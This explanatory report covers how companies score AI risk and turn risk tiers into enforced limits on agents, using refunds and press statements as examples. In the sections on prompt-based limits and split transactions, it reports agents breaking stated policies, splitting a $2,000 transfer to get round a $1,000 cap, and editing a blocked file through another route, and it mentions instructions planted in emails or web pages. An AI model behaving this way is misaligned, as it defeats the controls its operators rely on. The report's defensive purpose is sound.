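A company that sells a faulty document may have to refund part of its fee. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that do not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a judge. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and had issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the work had involved a language model.

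The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. A client can believe that and still want money back, because readers who find one invented source have reason to doubt the rest. Someone with a library catalogue could have found the false references in a few hours, at very little cost compared with the fee. The refund does not include the staff time spent on corrections or any contracts Deloitte failed to win afterwards, and nobody outside the firm can measure either.

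### When the content is correct and people object anyway

Customers may think less of a company for using AI even if its texts contain no mistake. Schilke and Reimann tested this in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), a series of 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. They described people and organisations doing work such as grading, advertising and graphic design, and varied whether these disclosed using AI. Participants consistently had less trust in those who did. Students trusted a professor about 16% less for using AI in grading, and prospective investors trusted a firm about 18% less for using it in advertisements.

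Participants saw the disclosed AI use as less legitimate, which Schilke and Reimann consider the main reason for the loss of trust. The effect persisted when they reworded the disclosure, and it was smaller but still present among people who liked technology. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. Unless the law requires disclosure, a company therefore chooses between a fairly certain small loss of trust if it discloses and an uncertain larger one if it doesn't.

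Human supervision may soften the reaction. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made readers rate a headline as less accurate and less likely to share it, even when the headline was true or written by a person. The effect was about a third of the effect of labelling a headline false. Readers assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision. Telling them that an editor had checked a headline might therefore help, although Schilke and Reimann's results with different wordings suggest that it would not fully restore trust.

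Advertisers seem to underestimate consumers' dislike of AI-generated advertisements. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade association, reported in *The AI Ad Gap Widens* (2026) that 82% of advertising executives believed young consumers felt positive about such advertisements, while 45% of Generation Z and millennial consumers did. The gap had grown from 32 percentage points in 2024 to 37. The research firm Gartner reported in 2026 that half of the American consumers it surveyed would prefer to do business with brands that avoid generative AI in content meant for consumers.

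Surveys of this kind record what people say, and shoppers who object to AI in a questionnaire may still buy the cheaper product. Sales data are much rarer. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which a financial company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human employee. The chatbot sold as much as proficient employees when it did not reveal what it was, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it did so at the start of the call. That is a far bigger drop than the loss of trust in the later experiments, but a sales call is an unusual setting because a customer who dislikes the caller can hang up. The study also predates today's language models, so its figure is a poor guide to how an AI label would affect retail sales.

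A fall in share price is also a poor measure of what a mistake costs. In February 2023 Google's new chatbot, Bard, made a factual mistake about a space telescope in a promotional post, and Google's parent company Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. But investors were also worried that Microsoft was overtaking Google in search, and the mistake added to that worry. Within a few months the shares were trading above their earlier price.

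### Why reputation is hard to price

The losses that worry managers most depend heavily on whether anybody notices the mistake. Suppose a badly worded text costs the appliance company €1 million if it becomes a news story and nothing otherwise. If one mistake in 10,000 becomes a story, the average loss is €100 per mistake. If one in 1,000 does, it is €1,000. The earlier threshold for review was about €333, so the company should release the text unread under the first estimate but review it under the second.

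The company can't easily find out which estimate is right. To rule out the higher one, it would again need about 3,000 cases, this time of published mistakes that never became a story. At an error rate of 2%, it would have to publish 150,000 texts to make that many mistakes. By then the products, the audience and the public mood about AI would probably have changed.

Other companies' scandals are of limited help in estimating the cost of a typical mistake. The known cases are the ones that attracted attention, and nobody has counted the wrong answers that customers ignored or that companies quietly corrected. Averaging the costs of the known cases would therefore overstate the typical cost. Those costs also depend on what happened after the mistake. Air Canada could have refunded Moffatt, whom its chatbot had misled, about C$880 in early 2023 and would probably have heard no more of it. Instead,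 the airline fought the claim, and its argument about the chatbot was reported around the world.

The damage a sentence does also depends on whom it concerns. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after a Google summary falsely called him a convicted sex offender. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that the First Nation later apologised publicly and the summary disappeared, but a correction may not reach everyone who read the original. In another pending suit, a man in Utah says many people refused to believe his explanation because they had read the accusation on Google, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026).

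A company that sets a tier by reputational risk shouldn't rely on a single estimate of the cost. It can test the decision with a low and a high estimate. If the decision changes, review is the safer default, as long as it is cheap and delay does no harm. Staff can more easily check the text for specific features, such as an accusation against a named person or a mention of an injury, than guess whether it will make headlines.

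Human approval also doesn't address some brand risks. If the greeting-card maker's customers object to pictures because AI generated them, an editor's approval won't resolve the objection. The company has to decide whether to use AI for those pictures at all, and it should ask its customers first, since advertising executives have misjudged customers' views.

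## How is the risk of an action scored?

A company that can't put a price on a mistake can still rate how dangerous an action is. It describes the action, lists the features that could make it harmful, rates each one low, medium or high, and combines the ratings into a score. It then ranks the action against others or compares its score with a threshold, and decides what to do about it. Krisper describes the same sequence in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) and finds something that can go wrong at every step.

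The action has to be described narrowly enough to rate its risk. "Answers customers" is too broad because it covers both explaining the refund rules and promising money, which carry different risks. "Confirms refunds of up to €60 and tells the payment provider to send the money" is specific enough.

### Which features to rate

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists such features in version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework divides risk into likelihood and impact, which corresponds to the stakes.

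| Part of the risk | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance for error | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Impact | Sensitive data | Sees public information only | Sees customers' personal data |
| Impact | Access to external systems | Uses internal tools | Sends data to outside services |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Reads a database | Changes a database or operates a whole computer |
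| Impact | Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Likelihood | Access to external systems | Reads a trusted internal knowledge base | Reads untrusted web pages |
| Likelihood | Outside supplier | The organisation builds and runs the agent | A vendor reveals little about how it works |
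| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent works through a fixed sequence | Several agents hand work to one another |

Access to external systems appears twice because it affects both the impact of a failure and its likelihood. An agent that sends data to outside services can leak it, which raises the impact. An agent that reads web pages may come across instructions planted by an attacker, which makes a failure more likely.

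The appliance company's refund agent would rate high on several impact factors. It reads personal data, changes records and moves money, and its confirmation may bind the company. IMDA warns that a change is hard to reverse once it creates an obligation such as a contract or a sale. Its likelihood ratings would be lower because the agent follows a fixed procedure for a simple task, although a fraudster could email it hidden instructions.

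The tables contain no weights and no rule for combining the factors, so the company has to decide whether one high rating outweighs several low ones. They also describe the agent and its connections rather than the text it writes, so the company needs a separate list for features of the text, such as an accusation against a named person.

### Four ways to combine ratings

A probability-severity grid, also called a risk matrix, has one axis for how likely the harm is and another for how bad it would be. Each cell has a preset risk level, such as "medium" for harm that is unlikely but severe. Other methods turn the ratings into numbers. Averaging lets low ratings offset a high one, while multiplying lets each rating magnify the other. A highest-rating rule uses only the worst rating.

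Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, use the highest-rating rule. ARC rates an AI system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy
- scope of decisions
- links between successive actions
- authority to act
- number of systems reached
- number of people a failure would affect, which ARC calls the blast radius
- memory
- reversibility
- control over other agents
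- sensitivity of data
- harm from combining pieces of information
- routes by which data can leave

A system is in the high-risk tier if it scores 3 on any dimension, or if it operates at the highest of the five autonomy levels by Feng and colleagues, where the user can only observe. It is low risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension.

| Ratings on the twelve dimensions | Average | ARC tier |
|---|---|---|
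| Twelve 1s | 1.00 | Low |
| Ten 1s and two 2s | 1.17 | Medium |
| Eleven 1s and one 3 | 1.17 | High |
| Twelve 2s | 2.00 | Medium |

The second and third systems have the same average but are in different tiers. Liu and colleagues intend this because they believe no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. In one of their examples, a decision support system averages only 1.42 but belongs in the top tier because it handles regulated data, such as clinical records. Under their published rule, the average never changes the tier, since any average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, although they say it separates low from medium risk.

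The table also shows the rule's weakness. The system with twelve 2s gets a lower tier than the one with a single 3, although the first may well be more dangerous. Long-term memory alone earns a 3, so a system that writes kettle descriptions and remembers the house style would get the same tier as a surgical robot. Liu and colleagues expect some people to find ARC too restrictive, but argue that flagging a high-risk property early lets developers build safeguards. That is a fair answer when the property is dangerous in its setting, but remembering a house style is not dangerous.

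*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also takes the highest risk rating so that averaging cannot hide the worst risk, but it rates complete scenarios of how harm could occur. A company using this approach would rate a scenario such as "the agent remembers one customer's address and reveals it to another", and would leave memory unrated if nobody could describe how it might cause harm.

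Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a product for AI agents in banks:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Impact (I) is scored from 1 to 10, and autonomy (A) from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The agent's tool score (T) is capped at 20, and a tool that makes irreversible changes counts ten times as much as one that only reads internal data. Adding I × A to the uncapped tool score would give a harmless indexing agent with 60 read-only tools 32 points, 30 of them for its tools. The weighted formula with the cap gives it 9.2, which puts it in the lowest of three tiers.

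Krisper objects to this kind of arithmetic because ratings are ranks, like places in a race, and a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Adding, averaging or multiplying them therefore has no defined meaning. The highest-rating rule depends only on the order of the ratings, although it still assumes that a 3 for memory is as serious as a 3 for irreversibility.

### When everything published gets the top rating

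ARC gives a 3 for blast radius to anything "enterprise-wide or public-facing". Taken literally, this puts the kettle description, the chatbot's refund reply and the accident statement in the same tier. Krisper points out that a factor with the same value for every risk does not help to rank them. Under the highest-rating rule, the shared 3 also overrides any differences on the other eleven dimensions.

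ARC classifies whole systems, and at that level a warning that the public will see the output may be useful. But its example profiles don't follow the rubric consistently. The profile for knowledge assistants, which include customer-facing FAQ agents, has a 1 for blast radius. The profile for agents that carry out payments has a 1 for authority to act, although the rubric reserves 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Applying the rubric strictly would move both from medium to high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that users may reach different results.

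Scoring each type of action separately avoids the problem. IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation company, did this for an agent that handles internal IT requests. For each type of request, Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. A password reset and a change to security settings therefore get different scores, even though the same agent receives both. The appliance company could likewise score its texts by how many people will see them before anyone can withdraw them, rather than by whether they are public.

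### When autonomy is part of the score

Using a risk score to decide how much autonomy to allow is circular if autonomy is one of the ratings in the score. The formula by Narayanan and Nagaraj is an example. Their sample inventory includes an agent that makes credit decisions, with an impact of 10, a tool score of 9.5 and full autonomy. The table shows the agent's score recalculated for lower levels of autonomy.

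| Autonomy rating | Risk score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no review of individual actions) | 33.8 | Top |
| 4 | 27.8 | Middle |
| 3 | 21.8 | Middle |
| 2 | 15.8 | Middle |
| 1 (a person approves every action) | 9.8 | Bottom |

The score that Narayanan and Nagaraj call "inherent" risk depends heavily on supervision. Even the impact rating does, since they reserve a 10 for agents that act without human confirmation. The credit agent scores 9.8 when a person approves every decision, which puts it in the bottom tier. If a bank let agents in that tier work unsupervised, it would remove the approvals, and the score would rise to 33.8, so the agent would need them again.

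The score does work once somebody has decided how autonomous the agent will be. The tier can then determine how thoroughly the bank must test the agent, which is how the two authors use it. ARC also includes autonomy and is likewise better suited to choosing safeguards for a system whose autonomy is already settled.

IMDA lists autonomy among its likelihood factors, so a company that turned the whole list into one score would have the same difficulty. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, avoids this. It recommends choosing the level of autonomy based on how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is, neither of which changes when a supervisor is added or removed.

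### Scoring before and after controls

A company can avoid this circularity by scoring each action in two steps. It first scores the risk before controls, assuming that the system acts with no approvals or other checks. Then it estimates the residual risk, which remains after controls, at each level of autonomy it is considering. Permitted autonomy is the highest level at which the residual risk is acceptable. Safety assessors already use grids to rescore a hazard after adding a control, as Pickering notes in *Risk matrices*.

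In the invented example from earlier, 2% of the system's texts contain mistakes, and a reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes. We now also assume that the appliance company accepts an average loss of €5 per text.

| Text | Loss from a mistake | Average loss before controls | Average loss after one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle description | €50 | €1 | €0.40 |
| Refund reply | €500 | €10 | €4 |
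| Accident statement | €50,000 | €1,000 | €400 |

The kettle description can go out unreviewed, and the refund reply needs approval. The accident statement exceeds the limit at both levels. It would exceed it even if one person wrote it and another checked it, because the average loss would still be about €100 at the human error rate of 0.5% assumed earlier. Since no arrangement meets the limit, the company has to choose the safest one available, and a senior manager should explicitly accept the remaining risk.

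Risk estimates that account for controls are the easiest to manipulate, because an optimistic guess about how well reviewers catch errors will make almost any action look acceptable. In the banking formula, requiring approval of every action instead of allowing full autonomy cuts the product of impact and autonomy by 80%. That reduction comes from the five-point scale, not from data on how many errors reviewers catch.

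The company should also keep both the original and residual scores on file. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to find weak points in a product, assessors multiply a fault's severity by other ratings, including how easily someone would detect it. Krisper criticises the result because good detection can greatly lower the score while the hazard stays the same. Similarly, reviewing a statement about an accident lowers its residual score but doesn't make the subject less sensitive, and the risk returns to its original level if the reviewer falls ill.

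Scoring likelihood and impact separately also shows what each control does. Approval makes a wrong refund promise less likely to go out, while a €60 cap limits what the promise can cost. If the company removes the cap, it has to rescore the impact, even if the reviewer is just as careful.

### Cox's case against risk grids

Grids are quick to use and easy to explain, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that they can mislead. A typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

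Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which applies a grid from an American military standard to two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The second spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but each one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. The grid ranks the second leak as more urgent even though it loses less than a fifth as much fuel.

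Rankings from a risk grid can be worse than random when severe harms are rare and mild ones are frequent. Company content may well follow that pattern, because people take more care over serious texts. Suppose a grid divides low from high at a 5% chance of error and a loss of €500. A newsletter with a 4% chance of a €450 mistake is low on both measures, so it is rated low, although its average loss is €18. A safety leaflet with a 0.1% chance of a €2,000 mistake is rated medium because the possible loss is high, although its average loss is only €2.

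Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this effect in Canadian data on twelve infection risks from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer. The grid still correctly placed the medium risks above the low ones, though the low category covered a thousandfold range. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that users should keep grids but use them to inform decisions rather than determine them. The real data contained no high or very high risks, so the test could not show how well the grid handles the worst cases.

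Krisper would abandon grids. He recommends estimating a range for each probability and loss, simulating many possible outcomes, and comparing the results with the losses the company is willing to bear. This is feasible for product descriptions because the company can count the mistakes. With only two accident statements a year, the ranges would be so wide that the simulation might not help the company decide, and a grid at least lets people see the guesses.

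Cox's comparison also ranks risks by average loss. A company may reasonably give the safety leaflet more attention than the newsletter if a mistake in the leaflet could injure someone, and the grid's ranking would then be better. But the company should make that choice deliberately rather than default to the grid's colours.

### Do assessors agree?

Any scoring method also depends on different people giving the same action the same rating. *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) studied risk matrices for hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors gave the same hazard very different ratings, and the differences remained large even after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute them to the assessors' beliefs and worldviews, which more training in the method may not change.

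Scores for AI security look more consistent. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 cases. They agreed exactly in 60% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. They disagreed mostly where a document described a control but they had no separate evidence to inspect.

A difference of one level in a single rating barely changes an average, but it can change the tier if the highest rating sets the tier. Suppose a system deserves a 2 on all twelve ARC dimensions, and an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each, independently of the others. The system would land in the top tier 46% of the time.

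Experts who score risk may disagree most when the stakes are highest. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI replies about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the replies, and they disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. Their disagreements were systematic, because they held different views about what an AI system should do for someone in distress. Averaging such ratings would hide a disagreement that the company needs to settle before it sets a tier.

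Concrete criteria seem to make risk scores more consistent. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used several language models to judge the risks in medical texts and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on severity was between 0.53 and 0.71 for categories with recognisable wording, such as a stated dose. It was only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medication, both of which require clinical judgement. Human judges might show a different pattern. The appliance company can check this by having two employees score the same few dozen actions separately. If they often differ on "could damage our reputation" but rarely on "mentions an injury", the second is the better criterion.

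## How does a risk tier become a limit on what the system may do?

A risk tier limits an AI system only if someone decides what the system may do in that tier and builds something that stops it from doing more. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil makes that decision. The paper compares an AI system to an employee who could do a task alone but must ask a manager first.

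### Permission below capability

ExxonMobil's framework has five levels of permitted autonomy. The examples in the last column apply them to the appliance company.

| Level | Person's role | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | One small task each time a person calls on it | Shortens a paragraph for the press officer |
| A2 | Instructions on | Recommend, while people carry everything out | Advises staff whether to grant a refund |
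| A3 | Eyes on | Carry out several steps under supervision | Prepares a refund and pays it after approval |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of single actions | Runs a newsletter campaign within a set budget |
| A5 | Mind off | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people authorised beforehand | Runs the whole customer service department |

A3 can mean either that a person must approve an action, or that the system may act without approval if someone can reverse the action or another safeguard limits the damage. A company that puts refund replies at A3 still has to specify which one it means.

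To choose a level, reviewers first rate the capability of the whole system on a second five-point scale, C1 to C5, which sets the highest level they may permit. A C4 system, for example, can get A4 at most. They then lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. ExxonMobil judges whether the risk is acceptable using a questionnaire it already had, so a company that adopts the framework needs its own method of scoring risk.

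One of the two systems in the paper repairs gaps in sensor data from oil drilling. When a user asks it to fix gaps, one agent locates them, another looks for the cause and a third starts a job that reloads the missing data. Each agent alone is C3, but together they plan and complete a job from a general goal, so the system is C4. ExxonMobil permits only A3, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt data that other systems use. A supervisor approves the consequential repairs. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because staff can compare the results with known correct data and reverse the repairs.

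The other system advises engineers, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can plan an analysis and query databases by itself, which puts it at C3, but it may only recommend (A2). Its conclusions often depend on engineering judgement, and nobody can check them against an independent record. If an engineer installs the wrong size of equipment down a well, nobody can undo the mistake. The appliance company's texts also differ in how easily staff can check and correct them. Staff can check a kettle description against the data sheet and correct it later, but on the day of the accident statement, nobody may know yet why the cooker failed.

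All the authors work for ExxonMobil, and they report no error rates or incidents for either system. The paper shows that a large company can apply such a procedure, but gives no evidence that the chosen levels are right.

### Tiers at Dayos and Tencent

The automation company Dayos used scores from the three questions described earlier to sort internal IT requests into three tiers. IMDA published the details in its framework.

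| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the request once the user confirms the proposed solution |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
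| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of new software | Nothing |

The agent closes tier 1 requests without an engineer seeing them first, but a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. Dayos says replacing its old ticketing system with the agent saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

The tier 1 examples are riskier than they look. A password reset is easy to reverse, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor reads in the account. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the impostor is the one who confirms. The line between an access request in tier 1 and a permission change in tier 3 is also unclear, and classifying a permission change as an access request would remove the engineer from a serious decision.

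Tencent, the Chinese technology company, limits its coding agent CodeBuddy by type of operation. CodeBuddy may read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains the command in plain language so that the user knows what she is approving.

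OpenAI sets a different limit for its coding agent Codex, which shows that two companies can put the same action in different tiers. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") recommends a mode for most tasks in which Codex edits files and runs routine commands in the current workspace without asking, but needs approval to use the internet or work outside the workspace.

Dayos and Tencent supplied their own accounts, and IMDA invites companies to submit such cases as examples of good practice. Neither account includes an error rate or a count of the mistakes that got through.

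### How software enforces a limit

Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argues that a policy restricting an AI system to certain computers is meaningless if the system can still reach the others. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and offers his essay as a start for discussion. For an agent that wants to refund €85, enforcement could work like this:

1. **Classify the action.** The agent submits a request with a type, an order number and an amount. Software assigns it to a tier by fixed rules, ignoring the agent's own description of how harmless it is. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that forbid actions first and the rules that allow them second, and sending whatever is left to a person. An action that nobody thought of then ends up with a person.
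2. **Check permission outside the model.** A separate program compares the request with the limits for its tier. In the design that *Faramesh* (2026) describes, the program permits the action, denies it or defers it. The agent must have no way to change this program or to reach the payment system without it.
3. **Hold or release.** The program lets a permitted refund through and holds a deferred one until somebody decides. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent can work on other tasks in the meantime, so one pending refund doesn't stop the whole queue.
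4. **Log the result.** The record should include refused attempts as well as completed actions, and the agent must not be able to delete it. OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform, by default keeps its logs in a folder that the computer empties at every restart.
5. **Refuse if nobody can approve.** When the approver is unreachable or no rule exists for a new kind of action, IMDA recommends denying it. CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules* describes the same default for sessions in which the software can't display an approval request.

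The last step would also hold up an urgent safety warning, which is one more reason to keep someone on call for those.

A company should test these limits by trying to break them. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* from Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA) recommends deliberately attempting forbidden actions before launch. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of asking the agent to clean up a folder and checking that it waits for approval before deleting anything.

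Reading the documentation cannot replace such tests. According to CodeBuddy's *Security*, a suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has put it on the list of allowed commands. But according to *Permission Rules*, permissions from trusted sources take effect before the safety check and can bypass it. A customer who relies on the fresh approval would have to test whether the system asks for it.

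### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its prompt, the instructions given to the model. The model usually complies, but nothing forces it to. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested an agent running on the model Claude Sonnet 5 in situations designed to provoke violations. The agent carried out forbidden actions in more than 98% of cases without the policy in its prompt, and in 13% to 15% with it. A separate model trained to check each proposed action let about 8% of forbidden actions through and also blocked fewer legitimate requests. A company that wants a firm cap on refunds would be unlikely to accept even that rate.

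A model can also break a rule because it lacks the facts to apply it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents general company rules but withheld details about the people and files involved. The rules reduced violations in risky cases from 95% to 41%. An agent told never to write to customers who are suing the company can't obey if the lawsuit appears only in the legal department's records. Software outside the model can check those records before it releases the message.

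An agent's earlier actions can also weaken an instruction. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small model that sent two email addresses it was allowed to share and then sent a restricted one. It refused the same request when the two earlier questions were about room numbers. A run of routine refunds might affect a refund agent in a similar way, but it would not change a fixed limit in the payment software.

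Software can block an amount that exceeds a cap, but no simple rule can recognise every possible wording of an admission of fault. IMDA accepts that another model may be the best safeguard for such risks, but the company then has to allow for that model's errors.

Blocking one tool may also leave the agent able to do the same thing with another. CodeBuddy's documentation warns that a rule against editing a file doesn't stop the agent from running a short program that changes the same file. Preventing this requires isolation at the operating-system level. The appliance company can do something similar by giving the agent that writes product descriptions an account with no access to the press page.

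### Approval of one exact version

The press officer approves the accident statement. Twenty minutes later, the agent edits it for style and changes "we are investigating the cause" to "we are correcting the cause", an admission that the cooker was at fault. If her approval applies to "the accident statement" in general, the new version is published under her approval.

*Agent-First Tool API* prevents this by storing the complete request when the agent asks for approval and then executing exactly that copy. Any change would require a new request. But an unchanged text can still become wrong while it waits for approval. The statement may say that nobody was seriously hurt, and at a quarter past ten the hospital reports otherwise.

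*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) therefore ties an approval to the circumstances as well. If someone approves the payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval lapses. Each approval is also valid only once, so the agent can't pay the same invoice twice. *Faramesh* similarly checks a request against the rules again after a person has approved it. Both methods work only for circumstances that the software can detect. The company could add an "injuries confirmed" field that cancels pending approvals when it changes, but somebody would have to update it.

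Approving every version separately would be wasteful for routine work. Tencent's permanent approvals cover a kind of command rather than a single use, which is reasonable when each use does about the same thing. That kind of approval doesn't suit statements about an injured child, because each statement is different.

### Small actions that add up

A model can get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model that had to correct a $2,000 payment under a limit of $1,000 per transfer. Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit. With a transfer tool and no enforcement, it made two transfers of $1,000. When the software enforced the limit, the model tried to send the whole $2,000 and failed. The enforced limit worked in that run, but a check only on single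 transfers would also have allowed two payments of $1,000.

The agent may split a refund simply because that is an obvious way to finish the task. A customer can also cause a split by asking for €60 three times. The appliance company should therefore limit the total refunded per order and per customer, as well as the amount of each refund.

The agent also needs a limit on total refunds across all customers. If a fault makes it grant every request, a cap of €60 per order still lets it pay out €600,000 on 10,000 orders. With a daily budget of €3,000, it would stop after 50 refunds of €60 and someone would investigate. Terminal 3, a data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, sets such a limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets a maximum for the combined bank transfer, and the hardware blocks anything above it.

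Budgets can also cover texts. An agent might be allowed to send 200 unreviewed replies an hour and need approval for more, which would limit how many customers receive the same wrong answer before anyone notices.

### Evidence for moving up

Zheng and colleagues expect permissions to change. The data-repair system could start as an adviser at A2, move to A3 once staff trust it and can reliably reverse its repairs, and return to A2 if conditions change, all while its capability stays the same.

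Before it stops approving each item, a company needs evidence that the error rate is low enough. Suppose reviewers have checked n items and found no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives approximately

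p = 3 / n.

After 300 clean items, the error rate is probably below 1%. By the same formula, it would take roughly 3,000 clean items to conclude the same for 0.1%.

The error rate must be lower when a mistake would cause a larger loss. In the earlier example, the appliance company accepts an average loss of €5 per text, so its highest acceptable error rate is €5 divided by the loss from a mistake.

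| Text | Loss from a mistake | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle description | €50 | 10% | about 30 |
| Refund reply | €500 | 1% | about 300 |
| Accident statement | €50,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

At two accident statements a year, the company would need 15,000 years to collect enough for the test. The test is realistic for refund replies, although a system that makes mistakes in 2% of them would almost certainly, and rightly, fail it.

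If reviewers find one error among the checked replies, the attempt can continue, but the number needed rises from 300 to about 475. The formula also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, the company needs about 500 replies in which they find no errors.

The company should decide in advance how many replies to check, and count every batch. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 replies without an error. If the team keeps testing new batches until one has no errors, that system has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The checked replies must also resemble the ones the system will later send without review, because 300 answers about toasters provide little evidence about how well it answers questions about pressure cookers.

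A company can also expand what a system may do within a tier. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave AI coding agents only to its own employees, for less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, it set up central logging and a list of approved connections, and it has now begun to extend the agents to other agencies. Dayos says it will reconsider some tier 3 actions once better safeguards have been shown to work in practice. Reavis suggests that more autonomy should require approval from more senior people, which would give someone a reason to ask for the figures.

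### Reasons to move back

If the supplier replaces the model, the 300 clean replies are no longer evidence for a higher level, because a different system produced them. The company should restore approvals until it has tested the new system. IMDA also lists changes to tools, the business and the law as reasons for a review, so a new returns policy would be a reason to review the refund agent. IMDA allows a lighter review for minor changes such as small edits to a prompt. But even a small edit can change a promise to customers, so checking a few dozen replies would be a sensible minimum.

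Errors should also trigger a return to human approval, and staff can count them by reviewing a sample. If staff check 100 refund replies a week and the true error rate is the permitted 1%, they will find four or more errors in only about 2% of weeks. Four or more errors in a week is therefore a reasonable signal to restore approvals, with about one false alarm a year. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the same rule would detect it in the first week about three times out of four, provided staff recognise the errors.

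Some events are serious enough to act on without waiting for a count to build up. If a single reply denies liability for an injury, replies of that kind should stop going out unreviewed the same day. Repeated attempts at forbidden actions should have the same effect, even if the software blocked them all, because they suggest that the agent has misinterpreted its task or that someone is manipulating it. Reavis proposes that the system drop to a lower level automatically when monitoring detects such anomalies.

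Moving back should need much less evidence than moving up. A false alarm costs the appliance company a few days of approvals at €4 each. If it waits for proof that the agent has become unreliable, customers receive wrong answers in the meantime. Moving back only works if the company still has people free to approve replies. If it reassigned them when the agent was promoted, the refusal rule will hold every refund until the company finds replacements.

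## What would risk tiers for automated content look like?

Risk tiers for automated content would sort texts and pictures by what they claim, whom they concern and how far a mistake could spread. Each tier would have its own form of review. A limited search found no recognised standard for such tiers, though one may exist. Two Californian cities have written rules for their own staff, several software vendors propose tiers to their customers, and the European Commission was grading translations by purpose years before chatbots became common.

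### Existing schemes

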